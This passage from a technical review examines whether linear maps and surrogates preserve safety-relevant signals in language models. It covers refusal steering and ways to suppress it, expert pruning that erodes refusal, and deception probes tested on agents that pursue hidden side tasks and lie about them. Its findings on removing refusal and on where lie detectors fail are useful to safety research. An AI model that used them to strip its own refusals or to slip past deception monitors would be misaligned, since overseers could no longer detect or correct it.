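The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues computed a steering vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, mapped it between the 2B and 9B models, and used it to suppress refusal of harmful requests. They report that the mapped vector had the same effect as the receiving model's own, in both directions. For instruction-tuned models, they fitted the map on a mixture that was one-third chat data, which may be why transfer worked better than in the instruction-following tests by Chen and colleagues.

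This test used only 15 responses at each steering strength, so the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points if half of the responses were harmful. GPT-4.1 rated each response as harmful or harmless without checking for a refusal, and strong steering can produce nonsense, which this rating would count as harmless. Bello and colleagues' formula for the carried vector adds the map's offset, which should cancel. If their code also adds it, every carried vector includes the same unwanted offset. They mention concurrent work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, which reports mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly uses a nonlinear map.

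### Probes and steering vectors across families

Models from different families have different tokenizers and training data, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about them. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested transfer between three such models, all instruction-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted a separate map in each direction on 12,800 neutral texts based on Wikipedia sentences, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. They compared only the activations at the last token, so they didn't have to match up the earlier tokens.

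They carried probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. They measured each carried probe's above-chance AUROC as a fraction of that of the receiving model's own probe. They also compared each carried vector's steering effect with that of the receiving model's own vector, using strengths at which both vectors disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in how strongly the model prefers the true answer to the best false one.

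| Source → receiving model | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81–91% and steering vectors kept 44–93%. Steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Results were similar for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question correctly, where probes kept 89–96% and steering vectors kept 30–79%.

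Sadeghi and Becker draw cautious conclusions from this. Before the experiment, they defined strong sharing as 80% or more and weak sharing as less than 50%. By those criteria, nine of the 12 comparisons are inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between the two thresholds. One comparison shows sharing for probes only, and two show it for both probes and steering.

Part of the gap also comes from the AUROC scale. The receiving models' own probes have AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, and this close to the maximum of 1, a probe can lose much of its separation between the classes with little change in AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation directly, carried probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine comparisons instead of 11. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they all involve the same three models.

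The controls confirm that the choice of transfer rule matters. Probes carried into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86–91% under the rule for probes. Steering vectors also worked better under their own rule in all 12 comparisons.

The maps were poor, explaining only 13–26% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on the truthfulness texts, compared with 48–70% on neutral text. Most of the truthfulness signal still transferred, because a probe depends on the map's accuracy along only one direction. Steering may have lost more than probing because of errors in the maps, in which case better maps would narrow the gap.

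### Better maps and worse probes

But a better map doesn't necessarily carry probes better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared several kinds of map across 30 directed pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Their simplest map, fitted by orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one model's activations to line up with another's without stretching or shrinking individual directions. The alternatives included ridge regression and several nonlinear maps.

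The carried probes detected harmful prompts in two datasets, true statements in TruthfulQA, and difficult problems in a math benchmark. This table gives the results with maps fitted on 20,000 neutral sentences.

| Map | Variance explained on held-out neutral text | Average AUROC of carried probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale factor | 0.41 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.870 |
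| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 0.66 | 0.875 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.58 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.849 |

The rotation fits the activations worst but carries the probes best. Alpman and Altun attribute this to how ridge regression treats directions in which activations vary little. About 97% of the variance on neutral text lies in the top quarter of directions, so errors elsewhere hardly affect the fit. Ridge regression shrinks the bottom quarter to about 12% of its original size and the top quarter to 88%, while a rotation shrinks neither. About 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the math probe, measured by squared length, lie outside the top quarter.

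This is probably at least part of the explanation. The maps that fit better do produce probes that are less aligned with the receiving model's own. But as the number of sentences grew from 600 to 20,000, the ridge probes' average cosine similarity to the receiving models' own probes fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while their AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87, so this similarity can't be what determines performance. The advantage of rotations is also small, about 0.02 with 20,000 sentences, and may not hold everywhere. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, rotations worked about as well as ridge regression in ten comparisons and clearly worse in the two that carried sentiment into Gemma.

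A least-squares surrogate for a layer could have the same weakness if a safety behavior depends on directions that barely affect R². Changing the text used to fit the transfer maps helped. Alpman and Altun trained a probe on one collection of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and tested it on another. After transfer, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 with a map fitted on neutral sentences from Wikipedia-based questions, 0.89 with one fitted on a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, and 0.91 with one fitted on unlabeled prompts of the same kind as the test prompts.

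### Results on safety tasks

In an initial set of 12 pairs, the carried probes for harmful prompts performed almost as well as the receiving models' own. Both had an AUROC of 0.98 on one dataset. On XSTest, the benchmark with harmless prompts that sound alarming, the carried probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the receiving models' own. The gap was larger on TruthfulQA, at 0.82 compared with 0.87.

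A monitor also has to work at a usable false-alarm rate. With 5% false alarms on XSTest, transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the receiving models' own probes. These probes used the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Probes trained by logistic regression caught only 51% after transfer. All of these figures depend on setting the threshold with harmless prompts of the right kind. When Alpman and Altun set it on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the false-alarm rate rose to 31% for transferred probes and 27% for the receiving models' own.

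The simpler probes may not be a safe default for every model. Sadeghi and Becker found that such a probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, even though adding the same vector steered the model. They used an earlier layer and no chat formatting, which may explain the difference.

Carrying a probe between models can also have little practical benefit. On XSTest, a new probe trained on the receiving model with at most four labeled prompts did as well as a carried one. Matching the carried probe took about 20 examples on TruthfulQA and 57 on the math task. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original training texts are available.

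Transfer worked less well for sycophancy probes, which predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simpler probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Much of this drop comes from the models often changing their answers on different prompts, rather than from the map. On prompts that pushed all the models toward the wrong answer, these differences in behavior explained 98% of the simpler probes' drop.

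The good results on harmful prompts are limited evidence about refusal, because a prompt's harmfulness is the same for every model while refusal varies between models. A probe could carry over perfectly as a detector of harmful prompts and still predict poorly whether the new model will refuse them.

### Deception probes across families

Deception is also a model behavior, and the evidence that probes for it transfer is less well controlled. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on one model's lies detected lies by models from two other families, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 and an average of 0.933. The three models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the lies concerned 24 simple facts.

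Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts, instead of using an affine map. The resulting 48 numbers have the same meaning in every model. His results show that the models arrange honest and deceptive cases similarly relative to those prompts, but they are weaker evidence that an affine map would convert one model's activations into another's.

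The bigger problem is that the models lied because they were instructed to. Honest answers followed short, direct questions, while lies followed a longer request to play a role in a story, so a probe could score well by recognizing the request. To address this, Nyoma trained probes on the role-playing lies and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. Average AUROC across families fell to 0.821, still well above chance. However, the bluffing prompts also contain instructions to say something false, so a probe that detects instructions to deceive would do well on this test too.

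Prompt length is another confound. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the others, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed, with the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 dropping from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding, so it isn't clear whether length explained the original result or the padding made the test invalid.

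Nyoma also tried steering Qwen2.5 1.5B with the difference between its activations on lies and on honest answers. Adding this difference vector produced a coherent lie in none of eight cases, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight. The probe may therefore have detected a signal that accompanies these lies without controlling them.

### A shared signal without a shared computation

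The results on the two Gemma 2 models show why a carried vector is weak evidence for a linear surrogate. Chen and colleagues connected the same two layers in both tests. The map from 2B to 9B carried the German steering vector almost perfectly, at 83% compared with 85%, but raised the loss by 39% when it carried whole activations. Steering in German only requires the map to be accurate along one direction, because the 9B model keeps the rest of its own activation, whereas the stitched model gets its whole activation from the map.

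Even if an affine map converts one model's activations into another's perfectly, the computation that produces them in each model can still be nonlinear. Suppose two models each compute the conjunction from the earlier example with a ReLU, and one unit's output is twice as large as the other's. Multiplying by two converts the smaller output into the larger exactly, and a probe on the unit transfers with no loss, but no affine map of the two input features can reproduce either unit.

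A failed transfer is also weak evidence against a surrogate, since the map may have been fitted on the wrong text or the two models may behave differently. Writing mapped activations into a running model and measuring its behavior is a more relevant test. After preliminary experiments in writing rotated activations or weights back into the model failed their preset criteria, Alpman and Altun restricted their study to reading activations.

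## How far refusal and its steering are linear

Refusal has three parts, and each could be linear or nonlinear. A signal in the residual stream distinguishes the requests a model will refuse. Earlier layers compute this signal from the prompt, and later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. In the conjunction example from the first section, the signal is fully linear because a single coordinate carries it. But the unit needs a ReLU to compute that coordinate, and a later layer applies a threshold to it, so both of these steps are nonlinear.

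Most research on refusal examines the model's internal refusal signal, but a linear surrogate replaces part of the computation before or after that signal, so most of the evidence on how surrogates affect refusal is indirect. Two studies provide more direct evidence by changing how a safety-trained model computes its output and then measuring refusal.

### The single-direction account

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely controls refusal in each chat model they studied. Suppressing that direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that the two results are complementary, because adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause a behavior and suppressing it tests whether it is necessary.

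Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argued that this account needs an offset. A purely linear account treats the zero vector as the absence of refusal, but zero isn't a meaningful baseline because real activations are often far from it. Across ten models, their affine steering method controlled refusal more consistently than adding a vector did. In one recurrent model, a purely linear method produced nonsense, while the affine method produced coherent text. The need for an offset is also a reason to keep the term b in a surrogate, though the three methods for bridging deleted layers omit it.

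The affine method still didn't give full control. At the same setting, harmful and harmless prompts had similar but not identical refusal rates. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their steering vectors may have been flawed or that nonlinear methods may be necessary.

The two kinds of prompts differ much more with simple vector addition. Addition moves every prompt by the same amount, and harmful prompts need a smaller push because they start closer to refusal, so this difference isn't evidence of nonlinearity.

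### Different directions with similar effects

Newer studies have found more structure in the refusal signal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed 11 refusal directions for each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some came from unsafe requests, and others from requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

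They then added each direction to the model and tested it on 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. With steering, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. The directions differed mainly in the style of response they produced. Those from requests that treat the model as a person led it to emphasize that it isn't human, while those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

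Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob. But any two directions will look alike if both make the model refuse almost everything. The researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths, though the directions from non-safety requests took effect more gradually. The direction from incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen 7B, where it produced refusal rates of 50% and 47%, about the same as with no steering.

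Their analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests why the effects are usually so similar. A small set of features is active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger number are specific to one style or subject. Different directions could therefore increase refusal through the same shared features. A surrogate that preserved only these might keep the refusal rate unchanged but lose the distinction between declining a dangerous request and asking for missing information.

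The categories differ more clearly under suppression. Suppressing the safety direction removed most refusals of unsafe requests but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% in the non-safety categories. In another test, which pooled all the categories, suppressing the direction from the main safety dataset reversed only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the first result unless the pool contained few ordinary safety refusals.

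Wang and colleagues studied how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behavior one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably both cause and suppress it, and adding more directions hardly helps. Refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested refusals in general contexts, such as a model declining a harmless question about nuclear fusion because it was instructed to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Suppression was ineffective in all four test settings in Llama, and it damaged the generated text in Qwen.

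This result doesn't prove that general refusal has no simple linear signal. The directions for safety refusal came from comparing harmful and harmless prompts, while those for general refusal came from comparing activations at the last token of complete responses, some of which were refusals. By that point the model has finished refusing, so the activation may reflect the text it has just written more than its decision to refuse. The test sets also had only 50 prompts per setting.

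However, the directions for safety refusal did little to suppress refusals that came from an instruction. If a company tells its model to decline certain harmless topics, a surrogate could preserve the safety directions perfectly and still lose those refusals.

### Where safety training stores refusal

The transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* give some evidence about where the computation behind refusal happens. Besides moving groups of feed-forward blocks, the researchers copied all the feed-forward weights, or all the attention weights, from a safety-trained model into a related model without that training. They tested the combined model only on prompts that the safety-trained model refuses and the other model answers. The table shows how many of these prompts it refused.

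| Model family and benchmark | Prompts | All feed-forward weights | All attention weights | Feed-forward, layers 8–11 | Feed-forward, best other group of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, TwinPrompt | 30 | 19 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen-based, SGXSTest | 30 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen-based, AdvBench | 30 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama-based, TwinPrompt | 30 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-based, SGXSTest | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
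| Llama-based, AdvBench | 30 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-based, larger check | 100 | 61 | 8 | 13 | 11 |

Feed-forward weights have a large and consistent advantage over attention weights, perhaps partly because these architectures have roughly four to seven times as many feed-forward weights. In the larger check, the feed-forward transplant also made the model refuse 33 of 100 benign prompts, compared with 2 for the attention transplant.

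The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is much weaker. A search that added one group at a time chose these layers first in all six of the smaller experiments, but they never beat the best other group by more than one prompt. Two of the six were ties, which the researchers broke by counting other safe answers. The larger check used only the Qwen-based models, and its difference of 13 to 11 could easily be chance. The agreement between the two families is suggestive, but it isn't enough for a safety team to assume the other layers are safe to linearize.

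The parts also seem to depend on each other. In the larger check, the feed-forward and attention transplants account for at most 61 + 8 = 69 of the 100 prompts. The safety-trained model refuses all 100, so refusing at least 31 of them requires both sets of weights, or weights that neither transplant included.

These results are a reason for caution because surrogates most often replace feed-forward blocks. However, transplants can't show whether a linear map would preserve refusal.

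### What a cheaper approximation loses

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, measured both refusal and the refusal direction after approximating a model's feed-forward computation. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward block with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts and adds up their outputs:

y(x) = w₁(x) f₁(x) + … + wₖ(x) fₖ(x)

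Some models also have experts that process every token. Running fewer of the experts the router chooses makes the model faster, but the result is an approximation that engineers usually check only for accuracy. It isn't a linear surrogate, because the router and the remaining experts are still nonlinear.

The researchers kept about two thirds of the chosen experts and gave nine models harmful requests, some with an instruction not to refuse. With this instruction, the rate of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points in OLMoE, and by 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU fell by less than two points in all three. The other models had no significant increase at this setting, and two of them became somewhat safer. Without the instruction, the harmful response rate of Qwen1.5-MoE didn't change overall.

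Of the 101 responses from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. Running all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that, kept the change in harmful answers between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three affected models. This works less well when a prompt dictates the opening of the answer or puts the harmful task later, because the model may then decide whether to refuse after those eight tokens.

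Potraghloo and colleagues found that removing experts moved the activation at the last prompt token along the refusal direction, toward the harmless side. Restoring only that component removed 97% of the first-token increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while restoring random directions didn't help. Applying the same shift to the original models reproduced 100% and 75% of the increase, respectively. In these two models, most of the lost refusal therefore came from an error along one direction, which did not show up in accuracy tests. DeepSeek-MoE-16B was an exception, because its increase did not come from the first token.

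A linear surrogate could make a similar error. The surrogate's error on input x along the refusal direction r is rᵀρ(x). Least squares makes this average to zero over the fitting text, but not necessarily over harmful prompts.

The size of the block's output also seems to matter. In some models, the weights w₁ to wₖ aren't rescaled after experts are removed, so the total contribution shrinks. This shrinkage alone increased harmful answers in all three affected models. Least-squares surrogates also shrink outputs, but toward the average rather than zero. The variance of a surrogate's output is R² times the original's, so at an R² of 0.25, its standard deviation is half the original's. Nobody seems to have measured whether this shrinkage toward the average weakens the refusal signal.

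Models that lose more accuracy don't necessarily lose more of their refusal behavior. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE with weights stored in 4 bits lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.5 points.

### Steering through a surrogate

A surrogate can also change what a steering vector does. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the input x of a feed-forward block. Splitting the block into its best linear fit and the nonlinear residual gives

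g(x + v) − g(x) = Wv + ρ(x + v) − ρ(x)

For the surrogate, the change is

W(x + v) + b − (Wx + b) = Wv

Adding a steering vector v to a linear surrogate's input x changes its output by the same amount for every prompt. The surrogate therefore loses ρ(x + v) − ρ(x), where ρ is the block's output minus the surrogate's. This difference contains all of the block's prompt-dependent response to steering. The residual stream also carries v past the block, so part of the steering effect doesn't depend on the block.

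The conjunction unit, ReLU(2h + 2c − 3), shows how much this can matter. Its surrogate is 0.1h + 0.1c − 0.01, so a steering vector that increases h, the feature for a dangerous substance, by 1 always raises the surrogate's output by 0.1.

| Features before steering | Share of requests | Original unit | Change in original | Change in surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
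| Dangerous substance only | 9% | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Request for instructions only | 9% | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1% | 1 → 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

If a later layer triggers a refusal when the unit's output exceeds 0.5, steering raises the original model's refusal rate from 1% to 19%. The model with the surrogate never refuses, before or after steering, because the surrogate's output never exceeds 0.29. Steering also changes the surrogate's output by only 0.1 on average, instead of the correct 0.2. One reason for the error is that steering can raise h to 2, a value that never occurs in the data used to fit the surrogate.

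Weak steering is a more favorable case. For a small v, the lost term is approximately

(J(x) − W)v

where J(x) is the block's matrix of derivatives. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, W equals the average of J(x), a result known as Stein's lemma. The surrogate then gets the average effect of weak steering right and loses only the variation between prompts. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian and steering is often strong, so this is close to a best case.

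In a transformer, people usually add the steering vector to the residual stream, which normalization then rescales by an amount that depends on the prompt before it enters the block. If the normalization step stays in place, the surrogate's response to the vector therefore varies somewhat between prompts, but only because of this rescaling.

### How steering acts in real models

The importance of the lost term depends on how much steering works through nonlinear responses. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of refusal steering in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models toward and away from refusal, then blocked some of the steering vector's effects and measured how much performance fell.

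| Blocked effect | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8% |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47% |
| All changes in attention values | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45% |

Attention values are the information each token draws from earlier ones. Steering worked almost as well when the researchers kept the attention weights as they would be without steering. This removes most of attention's nonlinear response to the steering vector, much like Golden's method of freezing a model around one prompt. But the researchers recalculated the unsteered weights after each new token, so the weights could still reflect earlier words that steering had changed.

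Steering's direct effect on attention values is almost exactly what a linear surrogate would predict. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that each attention head turns the steering vector into an output vector whose direction is fixed and whose size depends on the prompt. A surrogate that preserved the value matrices could therefore preserve this part of steering well.

The feed-forward blocks are where the nonlinear response ρ(x + v) − ρ(x) could matter, but the evidence about them is less clear. Blocking the steering vector's direct effect on these blocks reduced performance by 23% to 76%, depending on the model and the direction of steering. But this removes both the linear response Wv and the nonlinear one, so the loss could come from either. Cheng and colleagues didn't study the feed-forward blocks in depth. A more informative experiment would let each block respond to its unsteered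 input as usual and add only Wv. If steering still worked, the nonlinear response would be unimportant for refusal.

They also compared steering vectors from three training methods in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their most important connections overlapped by about 90% or more. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that different directions can act through shared features. A surrogate for one important component could therefore damage several apparently different steering vectors at once.

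Outside refusal, steering often works on some prompts and fails or backfires on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. Each steering vector was an average of activation differences between examples that showed the behavior and examples that didn't. Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector.

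Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. Prompt-dependent nonlinear responses would have this effect, but so could other problems. For example, if the training differences point in different directions, their average may be a poor estimate of the right direction, even in a model that responds linearly. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations.

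If nonlinear responses cause some of steering's unreliability, surrogates would make steering look more reliable than it is. When one affine map replaces a run of layers, a steering vector added to its input shifts the output of those layers by the same amount for every prompt. An auditor who tested a vector on such a model could conclude that it works consistently, even though it fails on some prompts in the original model.

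### Refusal with a weaker linear signal

A model that loses the linear signal doesn't necessarily lose refusal. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, made safety harder to read linearly to protect models from steering attacks. One method, the attention projection, compresses the vectors that one attention head per layer uses to calculate its attention weights. The other, the bottleneck, compresses the whole residual stream after the first layer to half its dimensions, then expands it again. The bottleneck consists of two matrices followed by an activation function, so it is close to a linear surrogate but not strictly affine.

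After inserting these projections, they fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with refusals. For the bottleneck, they also used ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Linear probes for harmful prompts then became less accurate in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, and slightly less accurate in Qwen2 7B. The table shows refusal rates for two of the models, with and without steering.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harmful refused, steered away from refusal | Benign refused, steered toward refusal |
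|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 97% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned only | 100% | 4% | 66% | 91% |
| Llama 2, attention projection | 98% | 28% | 94% | 63% |
| Llama 2, bottleneck | 100% | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| Qwen2, original | 99% | 1% | 11% | 91% |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned only | 100% | 9% | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2, attention projection | 100% | 12% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen2, bottleneck | 85% | 3% | 23% | 74% |

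Refusal largely persisted without steering. It was weakest in Qwen2 with the bottleneck, which refused 85% of harmful requests instead of 99%. The attention projection made the models refuse more benign requests and reduced Llama 2's accuracy on school math from 24% to 2%. As with the pruned models in the layer-removal experiments, a high refusal rate is little evidence that other abilities have survived.

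The effect of steering changed much more than refusal did. Steering made the original Llama 2 refuse every benign request, but made the bottleneck version refuse only 30%. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, because steering still made Llama 2 refuse 99% after the same fine-tuning without the projection. It isn't clear whether the modified models are less sensitive to steering or were steered with shorter vectors. The method doesn't rescale the refusal direction before adding it, so a weaker linear signal can produce a shorter vector.

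In these results, the models kept refusing while the signal became harder to read and steer. This is the opposite of the conjunction example, in which the surrogate kept a readable signal but lost refusal. An auditor who relied on probes or steering could therefore underestimate how much refusal remained.

The fine-tuning limits what the experiment can show about surrogates. Teo and colleagues trained the models on refusals after inserting the projections, so the models may have relearned the behavior, as with healing. They measured probe accuracy in the original and projected models but not in those fine-tuned without a projection, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from the fine-tuning.

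## How well linear probes detect deception

Linear probes can detect deception very accurately when the test resembles their training data, but they often fail on other kinds of lies. Most of these failures seem to have causes other than linearity, so they don't show that a model would lose its signal of deception if its layers were replaced by linear surrogates. The experiments below all probe models with intact layers, so they are only indirect evidence about surrogates.

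### How a surrogate could affect a probe

A linear probe scores the residual stream h as wᵀh + b, and it can work well even if the layers that produced h are highly nonlinear. If a surrogate replaces an earlier feed-forward block, the stream loses the block's nonlinear residual ρ(x). If the layers in between passed this change along unaltered, the probe's score would fall by wᵀρ(x).

If the probe's scores fall by the same amount for honest and deceptive answers, the probe only needs a new threshold. If they fall more for deceptive answers, those scores move closer to the honest ones, which can happen even when R² is high.

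No published study seems to have replaced layers with linear maps and then re-tested a deception probe.

Such a test would have to replace layers before the probe, since later layers can't affect the probe's output on a given text. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gives some idea of which layers matter. Linear probes predicted whether a model would answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement after an instruction to be truthful, deceptive or neither. Accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and peaked around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. The layers before the peak therefore do much to make the answer linearly readable, and replacing one with a surrogate could undo this. These probes predict the model's answer, though, not whether it is a lie.

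### Four probes on the same lies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of linear and nonlinear probes. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, and collects 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain one. In a typical transcript, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. Earlier text establishes the truth, so the same labels work for every model.

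Four kinds of probe were trained on nine models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, three of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. All the probes read the residual stream at six layers but differ in how many tokens they use and how they combine the activations.

| Probe | Tokens read | How it computes a score | Parameters on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one | a weighted sum for each layer, converted to a probability and averaged over layers | 43,000 |
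| MLP ensemble | one | a small network with 256 ReLU units for each layer, averaged in the same way | 11.0 million |
| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | final question and reply | joins the six layers, compresses them, and uses both the average over tokens and the covariance | 5.5 million |
| Axial | final question and reply | a small transformer with attention across tokens and across layers | 8.1 million |

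The MLP can detect a conjunction within a layer, which a weighted sum can't do. EFC is nonlinear mainly because covariance multiplies features together.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out ordinary tasks such as sending payments. In half of the runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for "No", which is a lie once the side task has begun, with its score for "Yes".

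On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, the MLP ensemble 0.94, and the EFC and axial probes 0.98. On the other larger models, all four were within 0.05 of each other. The share of side-task steps that each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate gives a more complicated picture:

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 30.5% | 39.2% |
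| Axial | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| EFC | 64.5% | 29.1% |

The probes rank in the opposite order on Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, so how much a nonlinear probe helps depends heavily on the model.

Linear probes also did well on politically motivated falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 questions that such models often answer falsely. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test excluded every answer that an automated judge did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made it easier.

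Only the comparison between the linear and MLP ensembles isolates the effect of nonlinearity, because both use the same activations. EFC and the axial probe use more tokens and combine the layers, so their advantage on Kimi K3 might come from the extra input. Comparing EFC with a nearly linear version that used only the average over tokens would show how much the covariance adds.

Even the gap between the linear and MLP ensembles may come partly from poor training of the linear probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained these probes by gradient descent at four learning rates. The loss on held-out data fell from 0.62 at the lowest rate to 0.34 at the highest, and was still improving at the top of the range. Whipp had the same problem when he trained a surrogate by gradient descent. A better-trained linear probe might close some of the gap on Kimi K3. But the MLP probe was also badly tuned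 for that model, and other settings raised its AUROC on held-out training data from 0.917 to 0.946.

### Quadratic probes on unfamiliar lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a simpler kind of nonlinearity. Their truncated polynomial classifier adds products of features to a linear probe:

f(h) = wᵀh + hᵀWh + b

This probe should do better if deception depends on conjunctions of features.

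Probes for Mistral Small 3.1 24B were trained on examples that included 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They were then tested on four very different kinds of lie. The table gives the probes' AUROC at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

| Probe | Lies about its identity | Hides knowledge of the user's gender | Gives wrong answers to hazardous questions | Denies hazardous knowledge |
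|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Linear, reads a follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Linear, reads a follow-up question, trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe averaged 0.42 across this depth and an earlier one, while the linear probe averaged 0.47. In Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe scored 0.56 and the linear probe 0.50, but most of that gain came from one dataset, where the score rose from 0.35 to about chance.

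The test put the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues trained the probes on single tokens but scored the average activation over the whole response. Scoring the average activation is equivalent to averaging the token scores for a linear probe, but not for a quadratic one, because two features can both appear in a response without ever appearing at the same token. The quadratic probe's poor results are therefore only weak evidence that feature interactions aren't useful.

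The last two rows of the table compare logistic regression probes that read the last token of the same follow-up exchange and differ only in their training data. Averaged over both depths, the probe trained on other lies scored 0.41 and the one trained on the same kind of lie scored 0.93. A strong linear signal was therefore available at that token, but the probe trained on other lies had learned the wrong direction.

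The within-dataset probes may succeed partly by using shortcuts, such as wording that happens to accompany the lies in one dataset. They also averaged only 0.77 in Gemma 2 27B, where some of the signal could be nonlinear or missing.

### Why a probe can rank lies as honest

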